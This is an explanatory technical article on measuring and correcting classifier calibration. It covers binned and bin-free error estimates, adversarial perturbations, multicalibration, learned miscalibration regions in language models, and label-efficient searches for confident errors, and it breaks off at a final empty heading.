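# Adversarial search for inputs where a classifier's confidence is unreliable, compared with calibration measured on held-out data

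## Calibration, held-out measurement and adversarial inputs

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. People use the confidence to decide whether to act on a prediction or hand the case to someone else. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If a calibrated classifier makes a thousand predictions with confidence 0.8, about 800 of them are right. Researchers normally check calibration by averaging over labelled examples held out of training. A newer line of work uses optimisation to search for individual inputs on which the confidence is badly wrong.

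Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration in the form that most later work has kept:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The probability here runs over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration belongs to a classifier and a distribution together. A skin-lesion classifier can be calibrated on one hospital's patients and overconfident on another's. The formula also conditions on the confidence and on nothing else. All inputs that receive confidence 0.8 go into one pool, however different they are, and errors in opposite directions within that pool can cancel. (A stricter condition, full calibration, applies the same test to the whole list of class probabilities. The top-class version above is the one that matters for confidence.)

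Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a dataset that is half dogs and half cats. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

### Measuring calibration on held-out data

Exact confidence values rarely repeat in a finite sample, so nobody can directly compute the accuracy at a value such as 0.8137. Researchers usually group predictions with similar confidence values instead.

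1. Draw labelled examples from the distribution of interest and keep them out of training.
2. Run the classifier on each one. Record its confidence and whether its prediction was correct.
3. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, for instance fifteen intervals of equal width.
4. In each bin, compute the accuracy (the share correct) and the mean confidence.
5. Plot accuracy against confidence.

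The plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. With n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M, it is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

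For example, a classifier's 100 held-out predictions might fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.95, of which 54 are correct, so accuracy is 0.90 and the classifier is overconfident by 0.05. The second has 40 predictions with mean confidence 0.70, of which 30 are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the classifier is underconfident by 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. If all 100 predictions were in a single bin, accuracy would be 0.84 and mean confidence 0.85, so the ECE would be 0.01.

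A second common measure needs no bins. The top-label Brier score, in the notation of Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, is the mean squared difference between the confidence zᵢ and an indicator cᵢ, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

If every prediction in the example has exactly its bin's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.1315. Miscalibration contributes only 0.0025 of that. The other 0.129 is refinement error, which reflects how poorly the confidence values separate right predictions from wrong ones. Because the Brier score combines both errors, a low score cannot show on its own that a classifier is calibrated.

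Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any bin, for high-risk uses where the worst case matters. Of the standard held-out measures, it comes closest to a search for failures, but it still averages over all the inputs in a bin.

### Temperature scaling and how recent classifiers stand

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score (a logit) for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one positive number T before that conversion:

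probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the raw scores that never changes a prediction.

Fitting T means minimising the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the true labels in a calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the problem is convex in 1/T and has a single solution as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted classifier approaches full confidence on every input. A classifier can easily make no mistakes on a small calibration set by luck, and the correction then makes overconfidence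 worse. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling became popular because Guo and colleagues showed that it worked very well on the networks of 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Those networks were overconfident nearly everywhere, which a single temperature can correct. A single temperature cannot correct the classifier in the worked example above. If that classifier has two classes, a temperature of about 1.34 lowers its 0.95 predictions to the correct 0.90, but it also lowers the 0.70 predictions to 0.65, when their accuracy is 0.75.

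The 2017 finding of overconfidence no longer holds for image classifiers in general. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer architectures with three older ones on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class photograph benchmark, and found the newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer group, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021. On images with the two most severe levels of corruption, however, a temperature fitted to uncorrupted images raised the ECE of another newer model, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no scaling.

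*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of corrections, testing dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 pairs of dataset and model. Correction clearly helps on image tasks with several classes, where the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20% of the methods. The best method, a carefully regularised relative of temperature scaling with many more parameters, beat close to 95%. On two-class problems with classical models for tabular data, the uncorrected model beat about half of the methods. Temperature scaling is no longer the best choice when there is enough calibration data, though methods with many parameters barely improve on it if they are less carefully regularised.

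*CalArena* includes no language models, whose calibration is less settled. Summarising earlier work, Mattei and Loureiro describe these models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but say that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning can both make calibration worse.

### Weaknesses of the binned estimate

The ECE is an estimate that can be too high or too low. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin offset each other. They constructed cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured an error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins, but at least twice that with finer bins.

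Small samples have the opposite effect and raise the measured ECE. Suppose the classifier in the worked example were perfectly calibrated, so that each of its 60 confident predictions had a 0.95 chance of being right and each of the other 40 a 0.70 chance. Bin accuracies would still differ from confidence by chance, and the ECE on 100 examples would average about 0.036. A measured ECE of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of check by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using confidence scores modelled on a real network, and found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. The bias also misleads people who use the ECE to choose a correction method. Choosing by the standard fifteen-bin ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three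 of ten models, while choosing by an estimator they designed did so for seven.

The choice of bins is therefore a compromise, since wide bins hide some of the error while narrow ones make it look larger than it is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, for a squared version of the measure, the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. The problem is worse when confidence values cluster. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 states on a scale from 0 to 100 when answering MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most of the answers sit on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changes the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

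Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, propose doing without bins. Sort the predictions by confidence, from lowest to highest, and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence:

C_k = (1/n) Σ_{i ≤ k} (cᵢ − zᵢ)

The total stays near zero for a calibrated classifier, falls where a classifier is overconfident, and rises where it is underconfident. One summary is the largest distance from zero, and another is the range between the highest and lowest points, counting the start at zero. In the worked example, the total is +0.02 after the 40 less confident predictions and −0.01 after all 100. Measured at those points, the range is 0.03, which comes from the 60 overconfident predictions. These summaries require no tuning, and their noise is predictable. Based on their formulas, a perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 10,000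 examples should have an average range of at most about 0.008.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers a different fix. It splits the held-out data, uses one part to learn whether confidence is too high or too low at each level, and measures the gap in that direction on the other part. Getting the direction wrong can only lower the estimate on average, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true calibration error. To compare estimators, the paper kept the outputs of real classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so the true error was known. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same points overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new estimator.

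An analyst who must report one figure would do better with the cumulative range or the split-sample estimate than with a fifteen-bin ECE. But these repairs all estimate averages over inputs that share a confidence level, and a few terrible predictions hardly change such an average. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes the ECE for this. Among 10,000 held-out predictions, turning one correct answer into a confident mistake changes the ECE by at most 0.0001.

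### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial search does not wait for a bad input to turn up in a sample. It starts from a goal, such as raising the confidence of a wrong prediction, and changes an input until the classifier's output meets it. The change is an adversarial perturbation. For an input x and a perturbation γ, the search solves

maximise J(f(x + γ)) subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, J scores how far its output serves the goal, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the search may make.

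A budget has no definite meaning without the norm used to measure the change. Under the maximum norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm instead measures the total change across all values. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a Euclidean budget of 8/255 is much stricter. A small budget also supports the assumption that a change leaves the true label the same. Under this assumption, a cat with faint noise over it is still a cat, and nobody has to label the new image.

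The search method depends on the searcher's access to the model. A searcher with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters, can compute the gradient of J with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel's value. The searcher takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside, and repeats.

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can add up. Suppose its log-odds are a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 values, each weight has size 0.01, and the current confidence is 0.70. Moving every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign adds about 0.96 to the log-odds and raises the confidence to 0.86. Random noise of the same size per value mostly cancels out, typically shifting the log-odds by 0.017 and the confidence by less than half a percentage point. Someone could therefore test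 a great many noisy copies of the image without finding one that reaches 0.86.

With black-box access, a searcher can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It can still estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the confidence changes, but doing this for each pixel would take thousands of queries per step. Practical methods change the input along random directions, or try random changes and keep those that help. Some searchers build a substitute model and attack it using gradients, but the resulting inputs may not work on the original classifier. The search is even harder if the classifier returns labels without probabilities. A failed black-box search is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed white-box search, although either can miss inputs where the confidence is unreliable.

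Emde and colleagues show how much such a search can change the measurements described above. Their standard ImageNet network had a calibration error of 3.70% on ordinary validation images. They then perturbed the images within a budget of 2/255, using the true labels to guide the search and forbidding any change in the predicted class. Accuracy did not change, but the calibration error rose to 47.23%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes average behaviour on images from the benchmark's distribution, while the second describes images found by optimisation, which may be very rare in ordinary use.

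## Finding miscalibrated regions in labelled data

A classifier can be badly miscalibrated on groups of held-out examples even when its ECE is low, and finding these groups doesn't require changing any inputs. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence 0.8. Half the inputs come from group A, where 475 of 500 predictions are correct (95%), and half from group B, where 325 of 500 are correct (65%). Overall, 800 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, so accuracy equals confidence and the ECE is zero. Yet the classifier is underconfident by 15 points on A and overconfident by 15 points on B. Someone who uses it only on inputs from B gets a wrong answer 35% of the time, although the stated confidence implies 20%.

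Finer bins can't separate A from B, because every prediction has the same confidence. Temperature scaling, like any correction based on confidence alone, must give both groups the same new value, and the best single value is the 0.8 they already have. A correction that distinguished the groups would give 0.95 to A and 0.65 to B, lowering the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375.

### The miscalibration field

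Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, describe errors of this kind with a miscalibration field:

δ(x) = η(x) − f(x)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives, and η(x) is the true probability given everything in the input x. With several classes, f(x) can be the confidence and η(x) the chance that the prediction is correct. A negative value of the field then means overconfidence at x, and a positive value means underconfidence. If the members of each group in the example are alike, the field is +0.15 on A and −0.15 on B.

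Calibration only requires the field to average zero over all the inputs that share a confidence value. This is much easier than being right at every input, which requires the field to be zero everywhere. The classifier that gives 0.5 to every picture in a half-dog, half-cat dataset is calibrated, but it is off by 0.5 on a clear picture, where the true probability is 0 or 1. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a constant forecast like this to show that learning a calibrated predictor takes no more labels than estimating an average.

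Nobody can tell from a single labelled example whether a classifier is miscalibrated at that input. A prediction with confidence 0.8 leaves a residual (outcome minus confidence) of +0.2 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated classifier gets one in five such predictions wrong, so one wrong answer does not establish overconfidence. An analyst needs either a true probability from some other source, as in simulated data, or a set of inputs over which to average the residuals. At confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, so it takes about 30 labels before a gap of 0.15 is twice its standard error.

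The definition is also awkward to use when the input determines the label. An exam question, for example, has one right answer, and a deterministic classifier either picks it or doesn't, so η(x) is 0 or 1. The field is then nonzero wherever the classifier is less than certain, even if its confidence is as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The useful quantity in this case is the average of the field over a region, which depends on how the regions are chosen.

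### Searching a stated class of groups

Anyone who can choose a set after seeing the labels can trivially find a miscalibrated one. In the example, the 200 wrong predictions form a set with confidence 0.8 and accuracy zero. But membership of that set depends on the labels, so nobody could recognise a new member in advance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks out a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked something about the group, or its members may have been lucky.

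Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a class fixed beforehand, where each group is recognisable from the input alone. The class could include every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out, and the groups may overlap. For a tolerance α, a predictor passes on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group's members, the average true probability among the remaining members who receive each prediction v is within α of v.

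The algorithm searches for groups that violate the definition. It starts by predicting a probability of 1/2 for everyone. For each group, it sorts the members by their current prediction and compares the average prediction at each level with an estimate of the average outcome. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts those predictions by the difference. It repeats this until every group is within the tolerance. If it started from the 0.8 predictions in the example, with A and B in the class, it would move A to 0.95 and B to 0.65 and then stop.

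The search has to end because each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. A simpler version of the argument compares only each group's overall averages. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, and the averages are exact, a shift of at least α lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by at least γα². That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4γα²) shifts. With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups of at least 5%, the limit is 500. Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy for the same reason, since a large correction always improves the predictions.

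*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* summarises the failures in one number, the error of the worst group in the class:

MC = max over groups g of Σᵥ | E[ g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] |

where g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and Y is the outcome. In the example, B has an error of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The factor of 0.5 is B's share of the population, so a group with the same 15-point gap but only 1% of the population would have an error of 0.0015. Small groups can therefore stay hidden even in a worst-group figure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the gap relative to the group's own size, which avoids this, but their guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share.

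The class of groups has to be limited for two reasons, the first of which is the supply of labels. Calibration on every conceivable group would amount to perfect prediction, which a small sample cannot support. The number of labels the algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and this logarithm stays small when the class is structured. For example, a hundred yes-or-no attributes give about 63 million groups defined by four of them, and the natural logarithm of 63 million is only about 18. But a population of N people has 2 to the power N subsets, so if the class includes every subset, the logarithm grows in proportion to the population.

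The other reason is computing time, which is often the tighter constraint because the general algorithm has to check the groups one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that faster search is possible exactly when weak agnostic learning is possible for the class. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts labels a little better than chance, given that some rule in the class does so, and it is known to be hard in general.

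The more recent paper *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that learning a multicalibrated predictor with error ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ labels, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow with the precision required. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as many labels for multicalibration, compared with 100 times as many for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, the difference disappears. Detecting that an existing predictor fails somewhere can take far fewer labels than learning a multicalibrated one.

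### Learning the regions from the residuals

Multicalibration covers only the groups that somebody put in the class. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar dispense with the list and learn the regions from the residuals. When the classifier is a language model, they represent each input by the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. A small neural network φ then maps these activations to a point in a 128-dimensional space. The estimated field at x is a weighted average of the residuals rᵢ of training examples, in which nearby examples count most:

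δ̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

This is kernel smoothing, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The estimate depends heavily on φ. If φ puts groups A and B in the same place, their residuals cancel and the estimate is close to zero everywhere, but if φ separates them, the estimate is close to +0.15 on one and −0.15 on the other. The researchers therefore train φ to maximise the average of δ̂², which in the example is about 0 when the groups are mixed and 0.0225 when they are apart.

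The network can make the average of δ̂² even larger, 0.16 in the earlier example, by placing every training example far from all the others. Each local average is then just the example's own residual, and the estimated field is mostly noise. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty whenever the total weight around an example falls below 20. The researchers choose σ and the penalty's strength on separate validation data, by adding δ̂ to the confidence and keeping the settings with the lowest Brier score. For test inputs, all the neighbours come from the training set, so the test labels do not influence the regions.

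The method worked well on simulated data, where the true field is known. In one dataset with three clusters, the classifier was overconfident on one, underconfident on another and well calibrated on the third. The overall reliability diagram made the classifier look nearly calibrated, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The researchers also tried training a network to predict residuals directly instead of kernel smoothing them. The network failed when the true field switched rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence, while kernel smoothing still recovered the pattern.

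The main study used twelve base language models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen-3, Ministral-3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers defined an overconfident region (δ̂ below −0.05) and an underconfident region (δ̂ above 0.05). They then measured each region's calibration error on test data, using a smoothed variant of the ECE, and compared the region with the larger error to the whole test set.

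In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse region's error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The largest excess on each benchmark was as follows.

| Benchmark | Model | Excess error in the worse region (95% interval) | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.132 (0.116 to 0.148) | 35.6% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 (0.113 to 0.136) | 41.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-1B | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.148) | 0.7% |
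| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 (0.075 to 0.095) | 39.2% |

The MMLU-Pro result deserves little weight because its region contains only about eight questions (0.7% of a test set of about 1,200), too few to measure a calibration error regardless of the interval. The other three regions are large. The paper reports an average region size of 41% of the test data across the 18 combinations, but its figures for the individual combinations average about 26%. Many of the remaining combinations showed no hidden structure, with an excess close to zero.

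On HH-RLHF, which accounts for seven of the 18 combinations, f(x) is the probability that people prefer the first response, whichever response the model favours. A negative field means that this probability is too high, so a model that favours the second response is underconfident in its prediction.

To check that the regions were not due to chance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels of six combinations and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each. The excess was larger with the real labels in all six. For Ministral-3-14B on HH-RLHF it was 0.117, compared with 0.000 after shuffling. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 0.135 compared with 0.063. Shuffling breaks the link between input and outcome but leaves the confidence inside the residual, so φ can still learn to separate confident predictions from unconfident ones. That may explain why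 some shuffled runs produced sizeable gaps. The larger gaps with real labels suggest that the regions reflect something beyond the level of confidence.

Two further checks support this reading. Runs with different random seeds produced similar fields, with average correlations from 0.81 to 0.98. Smoothing over the raw activations, without learning φ, found a worse-than-average region in 58% of the combinations, compared with 80% for the learned map. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions mixed questions from different subjects, so splitting the test by subject would probably have missed them.

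### Correcting confidence region by region

The estimated field can also serve as a correction. Adding δ̂(x) to the confidence could give a value outside the range from 0 to 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a formula that cannot:

- new confidence = f · (1 − tanh(α|δ̂|)) where δ̂ is negative
- new confidence = f + (1 − f) · tanh(αδ̂) where δ̂ is zero or positive

The scale α, which is unrelated to the tolerance in multicalibration, is a single number fitted on validation data, so fitting it requires a compromise. In the example, α = 1.26 lowers B from 0.80 to the correct 0.65 but raises A only to 0.84, well short of 0.95.

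The researchers compared this local correction with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. Both alternatives improved calibration over the whole test set, but their effect inside the discovered regions was less consistent, and they often made calibration worse on inputs where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without making calibration worse elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greatest where the estimated field varied most.

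This is good evidence that a correction based on confidence alone can't fix the problem, for the same reason that no single new value suits both A and B. It is weaker evidence for this particular correction, because the comparison used regions defined by the same estimated field, and the other two methods had no access to the model's activations. A fairer comparison would include other corrections that use the input.

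In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) look for places where wrong predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 are concentrated. They rank predictions by several signals, including distance from the training data, agreement among neighbouring examples, and how much the output changes when they blend the input with its neighbours. On some of their seven tabular datasets, the top of this ranking contained far more of these errors than the best earlier method found, while ranking by confidence alone found few. But even a calibrated classifier gets up to one in ten predictions at this confidence level wrong, so a cluster of confident errors indicates miscalibration only if it contains more errors than the confidence values imply.

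### Testing whether any region exists

Mapping miscalibration across all inputs takes a lot of data. In *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) test only whether there is any group on which the predicted probability is off by more than a tolerance τ. Their test for probabilities that are too low works as follows.

1. Split the labelled audit data into two parts.
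2. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual from the input.
3. Take one of these models and sort the second part by predicted residual, largest first.
4. Go down the list, keeping a running total. Each example with a positive predicted residual adds its outcome minus f(x) + τ, multiplied by the predicted residual.
5. Do the same for every residual model, and record the highest total reached by any of them.
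6. Simulate new outcomes many times using the probability f(x) + τ, and find the highest total each time. Report a miscalibrated group if the real total is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

With ĝ for a residual model and n₂ for the size of the second part, the statistic is

T = max over ĝ and γ ≥ 0 of (1/n₂) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − τ) · ĝ(xᵢ) · 1{ĝ(xᵢ) > γ}

where γ is the cut-off that corresponds to stopping at some point on the list, and f(x) + τ is capped at 1. If a miscalibrated group exists and a residual model has roughly located it, the total climbs while the list runs through the group and then levels off or falls. The test is therefore a search for a change point, a technique that statisticians developed for spotting when a process goes wrong. An early peak suggests a small group and a late one a large group.

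Suppose the second part has 100 examples from each of groups A and B, τ is 0.05, and a residual model predicts +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. In A, 95 predictions are correct, while a probability of 0.85 would give 85 on average. The total, before dividing by n₂, reaches 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. If the probabilities were calibrated, simulations for this one model would exceed 0.9 in fewer than one run in twenty, so the test reports a miscalibrated group. A mirror-image test detects the overconfidence on B.

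The split in step 1 is essential because the residual models partly fit the noise in the labels they learn from. If the test used those same labels, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to have a bad region. Fresh labels don't share that noise. The position of the peak still depends on the second part's labels, but the simulated runs choose their peaks in the same way, so the threshold accounts for this. Feng and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% at any sample size, however bad the residual models are. Bad residual models only make the test less likely to find a real problem.

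Splitting the data leaves fewer labels for each task. Feng and colleagues also offer a cross-validated version, in which each portion of the data is the test part in turn. This version detects more miscalibration, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the residual models stabilise as data accumulates. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) keeps the split and builds a single detector from boosted decision trees. Giving the detector more data improves the chance of catching a miscalibrated model and does not change the test's limiting behaviour when the model is calibrated.

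In simulations with ten input variables, the cross-validated test detected miscalibration more often than the other tests in every setting, and tests that grouped examples only by predicted probability did worst. Detection also depended on the residual model. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) was poor at finding the errors of another random forest, which had already fitted the patterns that trees can detect. Kernel logistic regression, which works quite differently, found more of the errors.

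Feng and colleagues then audited two real classifiers. One predicts whether a patient at a San Francisco hospital will return unexpectedly within 30 days. They found that it overestimated risk. The test's running total rose briefly and then dropped, which suggests that the problem affected a small group of patients. The number of contacts a patient had with the hospital was the second most useful variable for identifying this group, after the predicted risk itself. The other classifier flags toxic comments. It underestimated toxicity, and its running total climbed steadily, which suggests a widespread problem. The second most useful variable was whether a comment related to Black identities.

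In the preprint of *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on 250,000 patients to predict death within a year, and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000. The test's detection rate for underestimated risk reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Plots by age then showed that the problem was in patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. These plots are a follow-up, since the test itself establishes only that some miscalibrated group exists. Measuring how miscalibrated the group is requires labels that were not used to find it, because the worst group found in a search tends to look worse than it is.

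### Regions missing from the labelled sample

These methods can find only regions that the labelled sample contains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that theirs may miss failures on underrepresented groups or under new conditions of use. Cenacchi and colleagues argue that, without extra assumptions, finite held-out data alone cannot provide a useful guarantee of finding concentrated confident errors.

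The kernel estimate can be misleading in these places. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, it gives a value even for an input unlike anything in the training set, and that value looks no different from one based on hundreds of close neighbours. An analyst can catch this by checking the sum before dividing.

More labels help with rare regions, but slowly. If a region makes up one in 1,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten examples from it, but detecting a 15-point gap at confidence 0.8 takes about 30, which would require about 30,000 randomly sampled labels.

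## Using adversarial distance to choose which predictions to check

Unlabelled inputs are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. A hospital might have thousands of scans on file and one doctor with time to check fifty. Checking fifty at random gives a rough estimate of a diagnostic classifier's accuracy but will probably miss a rare group of confident mistakes. The doctor could instead run the classifier on every scan and use its outputs to pick the fifty most likely to reveal overconfidence.

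Research on this problem assumes black-box access to the classifier's predictions and confidence. The searcher has a pool of real, unlabelled inputs and can pick a limited number of them to be given their true labels by a label oracle, which is a person or procedure. The searches in the studies below cover only predictions of one critical class, where a false positive has serious consequences, and usually only those with confidence above 0.65.

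### Earlier searches for high-confidence errors

A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction that the classifier makes with high confidence. People did the first searches for these errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search into a game and paid players for finding web pages that a hate-speech classifier misclassified with high confidence. The players had to think of likely weak spots themselves.

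Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) published the first algorithm for the task in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. It assumes that confident errors cluster because they share a cause. In their example, all the dogs in the training data are black and all the cats are white or brown, so the classifier learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The algorithm divides the pool into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gets a label for one member of each group. It then draws from the group with the highest score, which is roughly the share of errors found there so far plus a bonus for groups with few labels. On pictures of cats and dogs, it drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

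Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that such a search keeps returning the same mistake. On their own version of the cat and dog task, the first errors it found were mostly tabby cats near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of errors by how well it covers the pool:

U = Σₓ zₓ · max over errors q found of sim(x, q)

Here zₓ is the confidence of prediction x, and sim measures how similar two inputs are. Across four datasets, a search that always picked the input with the largest expected gain in U scored 24% to 46% higher on this measure than the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

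Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, pointed out a problem with both approaches. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier should make errors at any confidence below 100%. Out of 50 predictions, it gets about 17 or 18 wrong at confidence 0.65 and two or three wrong at 0.95. A search that counts errors above a confidence threshold can therefore score well just by choosing predictions close to the threshold, without revealing anything about the classifier's weaknesses.

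The coverage score has a related flaw, because it rewards errors that lie near confident predictions even when the errors have low confidence. When Maurer and Bennette reran the comparison, they found that labelling the least confident predictions first achieved a higher score than the coverage search on all four datasets. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. The two comparisons used test samples of different sizes, which may explain the conflict.

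### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette proposed comparing the number of errors found with the number that the confidence values imply. They borrowed the idea from biostatistics, where the standardized mortality ratio divides the deaths in a group of patients by the deaths that the patients' initial risks imply. With cᵢ for correctness (1 or 0) and zᵢ for confidence, as in the Brier score, the standardized discovery ratio (SDR) over the checked predictions is

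SDR = Σᵢ (1 − cᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ)

For example, the expected number of errors in 20 predictions at confidence 0.9 is 20 × 0.1 = 2. If the oracle's labels reveal 8 errors, the SDR is 8 / 2 = 4.

A ratio from so few labels is noisy. In random samples of 20 predictions at confidence 0.9 from a calibrated classifier, the SDR is 2 or more about 13% of the time. It reaches 4 in only about 1 in 2,400 such samples.

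The SDR also doesn't measure the size of the calibration gap. The two are related by

mean confidence − accuracy = (SDR − 1) × mean of (1 − zᵢ)

In the example, confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so the gap is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. At confidence 0.99, the same SDR of 4 would mean a gap of only 0.03. At confidence 0.65, the SDR cannot exceed about 2.9, even if every prediction is wrong. At confidence 0.999, one error among 20 predictions gives an SDR of 50. An average SDR can therefore depend heavily on a few errors at very high confidence.

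Maurer and Bennette built a search around this idea. It fits a logistic regression to the labels obtained so far and uses it to estimate which other predictions are wrong. The search rewards an error at confidence z with log(1/(1 − z)), so more confident errors count for more, and subtracts a penalty when much of the pool is far from any known error. On the cat and dog images, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. On two of the three text datasets, where the overconfidence was mostly just above the 0.65 threshold, all the searches did about equally well.

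### When a ratio above one proves overconfidence

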